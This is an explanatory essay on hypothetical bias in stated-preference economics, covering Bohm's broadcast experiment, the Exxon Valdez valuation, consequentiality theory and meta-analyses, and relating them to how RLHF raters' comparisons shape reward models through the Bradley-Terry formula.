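# Hypothetical bias and what imagined choices reveal about real preferences

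## What an imagined choice is, and where AI training relies on one

Hypothetical bias is the difference, in either direction, between what people choose when their choice has no consequences for them and what they choose when it does. Economists have measured it for about half a century because governments and companies often want to value things that nobody has yet been able to buy, such as a planned bus line or a coast protected from oil spills.

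For example, a shopper might tell an interviewer that she would buy a box of strawberries at a certain price, then walk past the same strawberries at the same price on Saturday. She may have been telling the truth in the interview, when she had only the strawberries to think about. In the shop, she also has to pay for the rest of the week's shopping.

Companies that train AI models ask people a very large number of similar questions. For example, a rater (someone who compares or scores AI outputs) reads two answers to a stranger's question about taking a painkiller with blood-pressure medicine and picks the better one. The rater does not have high blood pressure, will not follow either answer, and will never hear what happened to anyone who did. Her choice goes into a dataset that developers use to shape how a model answers people who do have high blood pressure.

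An economist who doubts the strawberry survey can go to the shop and count the boxes people buy. The rater's choice is harder to check, because she rarely faces the same two answers when she needs one of them.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists infer revealed preferences from people's real choices, and stated preferences from their answers to questions. Most economists trust real choices more, but these exist only where people have had something to choose. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review of 57 published comparisons, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) point out that surveys often describe products or features not yet on the market, so there is no real behaviour to compare with the answers.

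These surveys are most often meant to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. Total willingness to pay is for the whole good, and marginal willingness to pay is for one more unit of a feature. Someone might pay at most $400 for a phone, and at most $30 more for the same phone with a longer-lasting battery.

Two survey methods are common in this literature. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a good, often an environmental one, and ask what people would pay for it, so the values are contingent on the scenario described. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options with different features, and researchers use the choices to estimate the weight of each feature. For example, a commuter might choose between a 40-minute train at $6 and a 55-minute bus at $3. After a dozen such choices, the analyst can estimate what a saved minute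 is worth to her without asking her for a figure. A rater's work looks more like a choice experiment than contingent valuation.

Researchers have not agreed on a benchmark for measuring hypothetical bias. Some compare survey answers with everyday purchases, while others compare them with choices in a laboratory, where one answer is drawn at random and becomes binding. Haghani and colleagues see this variety as one reason findings are hard to compare. In the meta-analyses they cite, estimates of the distortion in willingness to pay range from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 3.13.

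### From Swedish television to the Exxon Valdez

The Swedish economist Peter Bohm ran an early test in 1969. Economists at the time worried more about strategic lying than about imagination. A television broadcast is a public good because one more viewer adds nothing to the cost. If viewers must pay whatever they say a programme is worth to them, they have a reason to name a low figure and let others cover the bill. But those who want the programme have a reason to name a high figure if their payment doesn't depend on their answer.

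Bohm and Dufwenberg (2003), in *Politik på prov*, a report on policy experiments in Sweden, describe an experiment in which Bohm offered 211 randomly chosen Stockholmers a fee to come to the national broadcaster. Each wrote down how much they would pay to see, a little later, a comedy show that had run in the theatre but not yet on television. The broadcaster would show it only if the amounts added up to more than a stated cost. Bohm varied what each group would pay. One group would pay the full amount they had written down, another a fixed share of it, and a third five kronor each, about the price of a cinema ticket. In a fourth group, the broadcaster would pay for everyone.

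The average answers in these groups did not differ significantly, although the incentives pulled in opposite directions. In *Estimating the demand for public goods*, Bohm (1972) concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of people misrepresenting what they want. But Bohm had also explained the incentives to the participants, urged them to answer honestly as a civic duty, and warned them that their answers would be public. Bohm and Dufwenberg allow that these appeals may have cancelled out the incentives.

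Another group is more relevant to hypothetical bias. Its members answered a purely hypothetical question, and their answers could not lead to the show being screened. Their average was significantly higher than in the groups whose answers counted.

Contingent valuation remained fairly obscure until 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The loss to people who used the Sound was modest. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites an estimate of $4 million for lost recreation days. But many Americans who would never go there still minded the damage. Economists call the amount such people would pay to keep a place intact its passive use value, which does not show up in market data. A federal court ruled in 1989 that the government could claim compensation for such losses, and the State of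 Alaska paid for a survey to measure them.

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe their survey on the Exxon Valdez oil spill in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, and interviewers then took it to a national sample of 1,043 people. Almost half of the 40-minute interview described the spill, its effects on wildlife, and a programme under which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through Prince William Sound for ten years. Respondents then said whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a one-time federal tax, the amount of which varied at random between respondents. The share voting for it was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

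From these votes and a follow-up question at a second price, the researchers estimated a median willingness to pay of about $30 per household, or $2.8 billion across the country's English-speaking households. They chose the median out of caution, since the same answers give $4.87 billion with a conservative estimate of the mean and $7.19 billion with the mean of a fitted curve. The total therefore depends heavily on the choice of statistic, apart from whether respondents would have paid.

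Exxon settled before the question came to trial, for $1 billion in damages on top of more than $2 billion that it spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later adopted a programme much like the one respondents had hypothetically voted on in the questionnaire, and consumers paid for it through higher oil prices.

Exxon had meanwhile sponsored its own research and held a conference on it, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write the rules for assessing oil spill damage, then appointed a six-member panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

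*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) includes a study in which survey answers overstated the quantity of strawberries people would buy at each price, sometimes by as much as 50 percent. The panel thought the survey rather casual, and added that even a systematic overestimate gives some information about demand. It was more troubled by another finding, that people said they would pay as much, on average, to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000.

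The panel said researchers should draw a random sample and question people in person, or failing that by telephone. They should ask respondents to vote on a specific payment, remind them of what else the money could buy and of similar places that remained unharmed, let them decline to answer, and ask for their reasons. When choosing between designs, researchers should take the one that would give the lower estimate. A survey that met these strict conditions could, in the panel's view, yield estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". The panel was still persuaded that hypothetical markets tend to overstate willingness to pay, for private goods as well as public ones, and it saw no mechanical way to correct for this.

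Arrow and colleagues also noted, in a point relevant to AI ratings, that market researchers had found surveys better at measuring relative than absolute demand. The panel therefore suggested asking people to compare a new spill with a few standard reference spills, which should be easier than pricing it on its own.

### How a rater's choice becomes part of a model

Raters, too, mostly compare. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that raters are likely to prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that questions how much of this data reflects genuine preferences, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

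1. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. (In some versions they score a single response.)
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It is a separate model that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that raters would prefer.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

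The link between the choices and the numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward is 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. With equal rewards it would be 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

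Training the reward model reverses the calculation, adjusting the rewards until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters picked A in 60 out of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, but many of them use the same formula.

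Economists use the same equation to analyse choa choice experiments with two options, modelling the value of each option as a combination of its features. They have long had to ask whether the differences in value they estimate from imagined choices would hold for real ones, and the same question applies to the difference between r_A and r_B. The equation has no term for the consequences of the choice, so a click from a rater who imagined being the patient counts the same as a click from a rater who wanted to get to the next pair.

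Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the procedure: each rater has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling many raters' answers recovers the truth when they disagree. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on the later stages, such as better reward models and pooling methods, and too little on what the original answers contain. The same concern applies when developers use human judgments to evaluate a finished model.

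### Four things an imagined choice may lack

"Hypothetical" covers several different conditions, and a choice can meet some of them without the others. An imagined choice may lack any of the following:

1. A cost to the chooser. At the till the shopper gives up money. In other choices the cost may be time, discomfort or risk.
2. An effect on any outcome. Bohm's participants had this whenever their answers helped to decide whether the show would run. Those for whom the broadcaster would pay had an effect without a cost; the hypothetical group had neither.
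3. Knowledge of how the outcome turns out. Whoever buys the strawberries knows by evening whether they were any good, and can buy differently next week. Plenty of real choices lack this, for instance a patient's choice of a treatment whose benefit never becomes clear.
4. A preference that existed before the question. The shopper has eaten strawberries before. Few Americans can have had a price in mind for escort ships in Prince William Sound. Arrow and colleagues note that close to a quarter of people will choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if interviewers offer it, and that the same people pick a definite answer if they do not. Whether such an answer is a preference at all is a matter of dispute.

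A paid rater usually has little at stake in her choice and doesn't learn its outcome. Her pay is normally the same whichever response she picks. Some employers compare raters with one another, or with answers settled in advance, and a rater who disagrees too often may lose work. That gives her something to lose, but it rewards her for agreeing with whoever checks her work, who may not need the medical answer either. She also has no way to find out whether the response she preferred would have sent someone to hospital.

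Whether the rater already has a preference depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and that raters probably have stable preferences in those cases. They are more doubtful that raters have them when judging political neutrality, emotional support or harmfulness. The medical pair may well be a mixed case, because a rater can firmly prefer plain language but have no view on how two drugs interact.

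Rating differs most from a purely hypothetical survey in that it affects an outcome. Ratings change the model, and therefore the answers its users get, which some of them will act on. But each rating contributes only a tiny part of that change, and the consequences seldom reach the rater. The main exception is a user who picks between two responses to her own question inside a chat product, because she wanted to know the answer and may use the one she picked.

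## Theory: when a respondent has a reason to answer truthfully

Economists usually explain people's behavior by what they stand to gain. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, treat survey answers the same way, restating a theory they first published in 2007. Governments and companies use surveys to make decisions, so a respondent who cares about a decision has a reason to use her answer to influence it. Telling the truth may or may not be the best way to do that.

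A question is consequential if the respondent believes her answer might influence a decision she cares about. If she thinks nobody will act on her answer, or doesn't care what is decided, the question is inconsequential. No answer then serves her better than any other, so standard economic theory does not predict which one she will give.

### The simplest case

Suppose a town asks its residents whether it should build a footbridge and charge every household $10 for it. For one resident the bridge is worth v, and it costs her c. Let p be the chance that her answer decides the matter, so that the town builds the bridge if she says yes and doesn't if she says no. Compared with saying no, saying yes is worth on average

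p(v − c)

If v is 6 and c is 10, this comes to −4p. Saying yes costs her $4 if her answer is certain to decide the matter, and 4 cents on average if the chance is 1%. In both cases she does better by saying no, which is the truthful answer because she would rather keep her $10. If the bridge were worth $13 to her, the result would be 3p, and she would do better by saying yes. A larger p increases her gain from answering truthfully, but the truth is her best answer for any p above zero.

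When p = 0, the expression is zero however much the bridge is worth to her, so she loses nothing by saying yes, saying no or answering at random. According to the theory, then, even a tiny chance that her answer will matter gives her as good a reason to answer truthfully as certainty would, while a purely hypothetical question gives her no reason to do so.

### Small motives when little is at stake

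People may also get something from the answer itself. Suppose the resident enjoys appearing generous, and that saying yes gives her a satisfaction w, worth 10 cents, whether or not the town builds anything. A yes is now worth

w + p(v − c) = 0.10 − 4p

This is positive whenever p is below w/(c − v), which is 0.10/4, or 0.025. If her answer has a 50% chance of deciding the outcome, saying yes costs her $1.90 on average, so she says no. If the chance is 1%, saying yes gains her 6 cents on average, so she says yes even though she doesn't want the bridge.

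With w included, answers change gradually as p falls instead of abruptly at zero. Someone who values the bridge at $9 loses only $1 if it goes ahead, so she switches to yes when p falls below 10%, and more people switch as p gets smaller. The theory now also predicts which way hypothetical answers will err, which the original version does not. But w need not favour yes, because some people would rather appear thrifty. w may well be larger for good causes, where Haghani and colleagues give people's wish for a positive self-image as one reason for overstatement.

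In *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, Chen and Schonger propose using this slope to detect motives that concern the decision itself rather than its results. They vary the probability that a choice has consequences. In the bridge example, a resident who cared only about results would give the same answer at every probability above zero, so a change of answer would suggest that something like w affects it.

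Effort works differently. Suppose the resident has to read four dull pages to find out whether the bridge is worth $10 to her, and would pay 10 cents to avoid them. If she guesses, she will be wrong half the time, and a wrong answer costs her 4p on average when she stands to gain or lose $4. Guessing therefore costs her 2p, and reading is worth the trouble only if p is above 5%. Below that, she answers at random. Appearing generous pushes answers towards yes, but skipping the pages makes them noisier, or in the language of choice models lowers their scale. (If she always ticks the first box instead of guessing, the answers will lean that way too.)

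### What the theory needs

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions from Carson and Groves's work and prove that together they make a question incentive-compatible, so that the truth is in the respondent's own interest:

1. The respondent cares about the outcome.
2. The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
3. The question is a single yes-or-no vote on a single project.
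4. More yes votes never make the project less likely, and at least sometimes make it more likely.

Under these conditions, changing a true answer to a false one can only shift the probability that the project goes ahead in the direction the respondent doesn't want. This is true however other people vote, so she doesn't need to guess what they will do. The exception is a respondent who is certain that the others have already settled the result, because for her p is zero.

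Respondents can easily have a reason to answer untruthfully if the authority cannot enforce payment. If a charity asks people whether they would donate to save a wetland, saying yes may encourage it to start a campaign, and the respondent can still leave the giving to others. Similarly, saying yes to a company's question about a new product makes the product more likely to go on sale, and the respondent can decide later whether to buy it. Carson and Groves expect surveys to overstate demand in both cases. They also expect actual donations to fall short of what the wetland is worth to people, because some will let others pay. The gap between promised and actual donations would then exaggerate the survey's error.

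A third option can also give a respondent a reason not to choose her favourite. Suppose a resident likes a footbridge best, no change second and a car park least. If she thinks the footbridge has no chance, she may choose no change to prevent the car park, and an analyst will conclude that she doesn't want a bridge.

A series of questions, as in a choice experiment, can also give people a reason to bargain. A resident who would pay $50 for a bridge might vote against it at $50 if she thinks the town will use all the answers to set the price and might settle on $25. For a series, Vossler and colleagues therefore also require that the authority can adopt at most one project, that each vote can affect only the project it is about, and that each project in the survey matches one the authority might actually adopt, at the same cost. They doubt that all respondents to an ordinary survey will believe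 these conditions hold.

### Believing in the payment and believing in the influence

A respondent may believe that her answer will affect policy without believing that she will have to pay. Economists call the first belief policy consequentiality and the second payment consequentiality. In the bridge example, p stands for the first. For the second, let q be the chance she sees of having to pay the $10 if the town builds the bridge. A yes is then worth

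p(v − qc)

If she thinks there is only a 50% chance the town will collect the money, the bridge costs her $5 on average and is worth $6, so she says yes. A low q can turn a no into a yes even if she is sure the town will do as she says, whereas a low p only makes her answer matter less to her, so small motives can influence it. Poe and Vossler (2009) write in *Consequentiality and contingent values* that a respondent who doubts the stated terms may give "a truthful response but to a different proposal".

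### Votes on ticket stubs and trees

The simplest way to test whether people vote truthfully is to tell them what a good is worth to them. Poe and Vossler pool four laboratory studies in which each participant could earn a known sum if a majority voted to pay a known cost. Of 603 votes, 92.2% matched the participant's financial interest. Most mistakes occurred when less than a dollar was at stake, as one would expect if thinking takes effort. However, one group of students in Northern Ireland often voted against their interest with $2 at stake, and Poe and Vossler have no explanation.

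Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, tested the theory on a good whose value people had to decide for themselves. The design and figures appear in an earlier draft, Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*. At a sports card show in Tucson in 2001, the researchers asked visitors to vote on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 for a ticket stub from the 1996 game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. set a world record for the most consecutive games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone would pay and get a stub. One of the researchers had collected the stubs at the game, and only one of more than 400 participants had seen one before.

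In some groups, a successful vote counted only if a ten-sided die then landed on the right number. In two other groups, everyone got a stub if the vote passed, and the die determined only whether they paid.

| If the vote passed | Voted yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% chance that it counts | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% chance that it counts | 48.1% | 52 |
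| 20% chance that it counts | 44.0% | 50 |
| Purely hypothetical | 60.3% | 58 |
| Stub for certain, 80% chance of paying | 58.2% | 55 |
| Stub for certain, 20% chance of paying | 71.4% | 49 |

The share voting yes hardly changed as long as the vote had some chance of counting, but it was significantly higher when the vote was hypothetical. Hypothetical votes were also noisier, once the researchers allowed for age, income and whether the participant was a dealer. Poe and Vossler report a larger difference from a similar experiment by Landry and List, again with a $10 price: 19% voted yes when the vote counted for certain, 20% when it had a 50% chance of counting and 75% when it was hypothetical.

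The free stubs gave some people who would not have paid $10 a reason to vote yes. If the vote succeeds, a participant who values the stub at $6 loses $2 on average when the chance of paying is 80% (6 − 8), and gains $4 on average when it is 20% (6 − 2). More people voted yes in these two groups, as the theory predicts, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

The results are less clear about small motives such as w. If 49 other people are each equally likely to vote either way, the 50th has about an 11% chance of deciding the result, and when the vote itself has only a 20% chance of counting, p is about 2%. Ten cents' worth of satisfaction should be enough to make someone who values the stub at $6 vote yes. The votes don't show this shift toward yes, perhaps because the satisfaction was smaller or because people ignored the odds and just asked themselves whether they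 wanted the stub for $10. But in a group of 50, chance alone can easily move the share of yes votes by 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Vossler and colleagues ran a test closer to an ordinary choice experiment. In 2009 they asked 220 people in Quebec City to vote on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a cost to each participant of between 10 and 75 Canadian dollars. Everyone knew that the results would go to policymakers. In three of the four groups, the votes could also lead to a real planting that participants would pay for, out of the C$100 they had received on arrival:

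- In the first group, a die picked one project, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
- In the second, each vote put a poker chip in a bag, and one draw decided what happened.
- In the third, participants knew that their votes would help decide which project might go ahead, but not how.

The fourth group received C$50 and only gave their opinions. They were willing to pay an average of C$59.63 for a roadside strip 600 metres long and three rows wide, 32% more than the first group's C$45.05. Willingness to pay did not differ significantly among the three paying groups. But votes were much noisier with the bag than with the die, even though the two rules gave each project the same chance for the same votes. People may answer more consistently when they can see how their answers will count.

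Vossler and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the fourth group, 25 of the 55 answered "weakly" or less. Without these 25, the group's willingness to pay no longer differed significantly from that of the people who paid. This fits the theory, but the remaining 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers also could not assign beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't.

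Poe and Vossler describe an experiment by Vossler and Evans in which the organisers did assign the conditions. Students voted on whether everyone in the session should pay for a recycling container on campus. Some knew that a majority would decide. Others heard only that the organisers would treat their votes as advice and that more yes votes would make the container more likely. These two groups were willing to pay about the same amount. A third group, whose votes were purely hypothetical, was willing to pay about twice as much.

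Carson and Groves conclude that experiments comparing real choices with purely hypothetical ones are "completely useless" for judging surveys that may influence a decision. They think it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey and then ignore it. But the theory depends on what respondents believe, and in Quebec nearly half the opinion group thought their answers would have little influence, although the organisers had promised to pass them on. The hypothetical experiments are still informative about people who think this way. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of such respondents with survey scripts that stress consequences.

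### What a rater gains from an answer

For a rater, p and v − c are both close to zero, since her choice barely changes the model and the result seldom affects her. Her payoff depends mostly on her pay, her effort and any satisfaction she takes in doing the job well. At $1 per comparison, she makes $10 an hour if she reads carefully and takes six minutes on each, but $30 if she skims and takes two. The risk of losing work after an audit gives her a reason to slow down.

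A greater stake would not necessarily make a rater truthful. Her choice between two answers also affects how the model responds to prompts she will never see, so ratings break the condition that each vote affect only one project. A rater who is tired of long answers may reject one even when it is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a model by Hao and Duan in which raters misreport their preferences to move the combined result toward what they want.

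Bonuses can distort ratings too. Liu and colleagues mention contracts that compare raters' answers as one of the existing methods of quality control. In the simplest version, a rater earns a bonus, say 20 cents, if her choice matches that of another rater drawn at random. Suppose she thinks response A is better but expects 70% of raters to choose B because it is longer and sounds more confident. Choosing A earns her 6 cents on average, and choosing B earns her 14. Unless honesty is worth more than 8 cents to her, she does better by reporting what she expects the majority to say.

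If the other raters expect the same majority and reason in the same way, the minority's preference disappears from the data. With honest answers, 70 out of 100 raters would choose B, and the best-fitting difference in reward would be the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If all 100 choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula has no best-fitting difference, because a larger one always fits better. The reward model would then learn that B is overwhelmingly better even though 30 raters preferred A, and the employer would see perfect agreement.

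### Models of rater pay

Liu and colleagues study rater pay with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) but cannot observe how hard the agent works. The company first announces how it will pay, and the rater then decides how carefully to work, weighing the pay against the effort. The company has to offer enough to make the job worth taking, and has to accept that the rater will choose the level of care that suits her best.

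Suppose a rater needs $10 to make up for the effort of working carefully on a batch. Careful raters pass the company's check 90% of the time, and careless ones 50%. If passing earns a bonus, care raises her chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, so she gains from working carefully when the bonus is above $25. A better check would widen the gap between the two pass rates and allow a smaller bonus.

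It is hard to design such a check for preferences because two careful people may prefer different responses, so an expert's disagreement with a rater doesn't show that the rater was careless. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a rater is consistent with herself. They also compare a bonus for passing a test with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could see quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more answers. If it checks four times as many, the shortfall drops to a little under half of its original size with the bonus and to about a quarter with proportional pay.

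*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model for test questions that the company mixes in with the ordinary work. The analysis implies that these golden questions should have highly certain answers, since otherwise a careful rater might fail them. They should also look like the rest of the work, or a rater could save her attention for them. In an experiment with paid participants recruited online, golden questions were better than the attention checks common in surveys at revealing how raters were working.

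In one version of the model, the rater's commitment, θ, enters the Bradley-Terry formula directly:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

When the difference in reward is 1, a fully committed rater (θ = 1) picks A 73% of the time. This falls to 62% at θ = 0.5 and 50% at θ = 0. Choice modellers would call θ the scale. A careless rater in this model is noisier than a careful one, but she still usually favours the same response. The model cannot represent a rater who reads both responses closely and consistently prefers the one that sounds more confident, when a patient would do better with the other.

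Pay can therefore motivate a rater to make an effort, at least where the company can detect it, but it can less easily give her a stake in the answer. Golden questions need nearly certain answers, so they exclude contested comparisons, where having to live with the result might change a person's mind. A careful rater can pass every test about painkillers and still give little weight to a side effect she will never have. To reward her for choosing the response that works out better for patients, the company would have to find out what happened to patients who followed each response.

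## Experiments that ask for the same choice with and without payment

The most direct way to measure hypothetical bias is to ask two randomly assigned groups the same question and make only one of them pay. Members of the first group read about a good, such as a coffee mug, and state the most they would pay if it were for sale. Members of the second read the same description but know that their answers can lead to a sale. If the average answers differ by more than chance can explain, the prospect of paying is the likely cause. Economists usually report the result as the first group's average divided by the second's, so averages of $9 and $6 give a ratio of 1.5.

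The second group needs a reason to tell the truth, because people who had to pay the price they named would name a low one. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes two common solutions. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, each participant writes down the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. She buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than her figure, and otherwise buys nothing.

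Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her. If she writes $9 and the price is $8, she pays $2 more than the mug is worth to her. If she writes $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. She avoids both mistakes by writing $6.

Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995), in *Homegrown Values and Hypothetical Surveys*, compared real and hypothetical answers to yes-or-no questions about buying ordinary private goods. "Homegrown" values are those participants bring with them, unlike the sums experimenters assign in a laboratory vote. The researchers offered one of the goods, an electric juicer, to members of a church group. Apart from the place and the people, the procedure was much like a campus experiment, and the hypothetical answers again overstated demand.

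Brown and Taylor (2000) found a much larger gap for a public good, the protection of rainforest land. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) reports that women said they would pay an average of $27.97, while women in the real condition paid $3.23. For men, the averages were $72.22 and $6.14. The men's overstatement was 2.7 times the women's in dollars, but the ratios of stated to actual payment were closer, at 11.8 for men and 8.7 for women.

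Other experiments have found little or no gap, and researchers sometimes disagree about the same data. Dickie, Fisher and Gerking (1987) concluded that people valued pints of strawberries about equally in a survey and in a real sale. Harrison and Rutström later analyzed the results in more detail and calculated that the hypothetical values were 58% higher on average.

### How large the gap is

Several meta-analyses have pooled the results of such experiments. List and Gallet (2001) put the average ratio at about 3, and Little and Berrens (2004) found a similar figure, although in their main analysis they considered only whether each comparison showed a statistically significant gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) were stricter, excluding comparisons in which the two groups had answered different kinds of question,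 because that difference could explain part of the gap.

Penn and Hu (2018) searched most widely in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewing more than 500 published and unpublished articles. Crane (2018) reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that, on average, people said they would pay almost twice what they actually paid. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) updated the earlier collections in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only goods and services that consumers buy for themselves.

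| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Ratio of hypothetical to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 on average |
| Little and Berrens | 53 | 85 | 3.13 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | almost 2 on average |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 | 159 | mean 3.2 (84 comparisons), pooled 1.79 (54 comparisons) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
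| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 on average |

The three newest meta-analyses, from 2019 and 2020, give the best current estimates. For ordinary consumer goods, people overstate what they would pay by about a fifth. Across all kinds of goods, the typical overstatement is about 40%, but a minority of experiments find hypothetical values several times the real ones. In 16 of the 115 comparisons that Schmidt and Bijmolt analysed, people paid more than others had said they would.

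These ratios measure how far hypothetical answers are off on average. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) separates this average error from whether hypothetical stakes change the effect of something the experimenter varies. For example, hypothetical and real buyers might both value plain coffee at $4, while a fair-trade label adds $3 for hypothetical buyers and only $1 for real ones.

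### Why the averages disagree

Suppose five experiments find ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 10. Their mean is 3.0, although four of the five are 1.5 or lower. Without the last experiment, the mean would be 1.25. The median, or middle value, of all five is 1.3.

Murphy and colleagues gathered 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual value, and a few large ones raise the mean. The ten largest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. Half of all the ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.50, while the largest is 25.08. Saying that people overstate by a factor of two or three is therefore accurate for the mean but misleading for most of the experiments.

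Some researchers average the logarithms of the ratios and convert the result back, which gives extreme values less influence. With the five invented ratios, this produces 1.9 instead of 3.0. Schmidt and Bijmolt worked with logarithms, so part of the gap between their 1.21 and the older figures comes from the averaging method. The method also helps explain why Kanya and colleagues report both 3.2 and 1.79. The 3.2 is a simple average. For the 1.79, they averaged logarithms and gave more weight to more precise comparisons, and they could use only the 54 comparisons with enough information to judge precision.

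Researchers also have to decide whether to exclude extreme results. Schmidt and Bijmolt removed two, including one by Neill and colleagues (1994) in which participants said they would pay $109 but paid $12. Murphy and colleagues thought it premature to dismiss such cases, since nobody knew what caused them. They looked for a pattern among the largest ratios of stated to actual payments and found none. Excluding these cases gives a better picture of the usual experiment, but someone planning a survey would also want to know how often a ninefold error might occur.

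A single study can also skew the average by supplying many comparisons. Murphy and colleagues collected 83 ratios, and 17 of them came from Sinden (1988), one of the minority of studies that found no clear gap. When they first averaged similar comparisons within each study, which reduced Sinden's 17 ratios to two, the overall mean rose from 2.60 to 3.26 and the median from 1.35 to 1.50.

The collections also mix plain questions with questions that researchers had adjusted to reduce the gap, for instance by warning people about it. Atozou and colleagues separated the two and found a mean of 2.52 and a median of 1.58 for the 291 comparisons without an adjustment, and a mean of 1.42 and a median of 1.08 for the 171 with one. A meta-analysis that includes more of the adjusted questions will therefore tend to report a smaller gap. For an ordinary hypothetical question, 1.58 is a better guide than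 1.41.

Sometimes the two conditions differ in more than the payment. List and Gallet found larger gaps when people stated the least they would accept to give something up than when they stated the most they would pay to get it. That difference depends on two of their eight comparisons of the first kind. Murphy and colleagues point out that these two had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others, and that both came from a single study that compared an open question with an auction.

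Such mismatches remain common. Kanya and colleagues found them in about nine out of ten comparisons for health goods. In an environmental study they include, 122 people answered the hypothetical question and 15,781 answered the real one.

Publication bias could inflate the averages if journals prefer studies that find a gap. Researchers check for it with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies scatter more widely than those from large ones, and if the small studies that find small gaps go unpublished, one side of the scatter is missing. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a symmetrical plot, and about a fifth of their results came from unpublished work. Kanya and colleagues found signs of publication bias in their plots, but they caution that the plots ignore differences in study design. Experiments with public goods could make a plot lopsided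 simply by being small and having large gaps.

The experiments' results still differ. Kanya and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation among the ratios they pooled reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance, but they could not trace those differences to any one feature of the studies.

### What makes the gap larger

The evidence is mixed on whether public goods, the most commonly suspected cause of large gaps between hypothetical and real values, produce larger gaps than private goods. List and Gallet found that they do, as did Penn and Hu. Kanya and colleagues' simple averages also show a higher ratio for public goods, at 4.92 against 2.49 for private ones. But Foster and Burrows (2017), with 432 comparisons, found larger gaps for private goods, and Atozou and colleagues' medians are almost the same, at 1.39 for public and 1.41 for private. The typical overstatement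 may therefore be no larger for public goods, even if the extreme cases are worse.

The method of payment may explain some of the high averages. Experiments on public goods often ask for donations, and Kanya and colleagues find an average ratio of 4.53 for donations and 2.83 for fees. As Carson and Groves argue, such ratios exaggerate the survey's error when people leave others to donate.

For private goods, the gap depends on how hard the good is to judge. Schmidt and Bijmolt distinguish convenience goods, which people buy with little thought, from specialty goods, which they search for at length. They predict that people asked directly will overstate what they would pay by 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods. They attribute the difference to buyers finding it harder to work out how useful a specialty good would be. They also expected a larger gap for new products, but found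 no measurable difference.

Higher prices might also widen the gap. In the main model of Murphy and colleagues, a stated value of $7.18 corresponds to a real value of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, while a stated value of $26.55 corresponds to a real value of $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because exaggerated answers raise both the stated value and the ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt sorted goods by real value instead and found a much weaker trend, with the ratio rising by about 2% for every extra $100.

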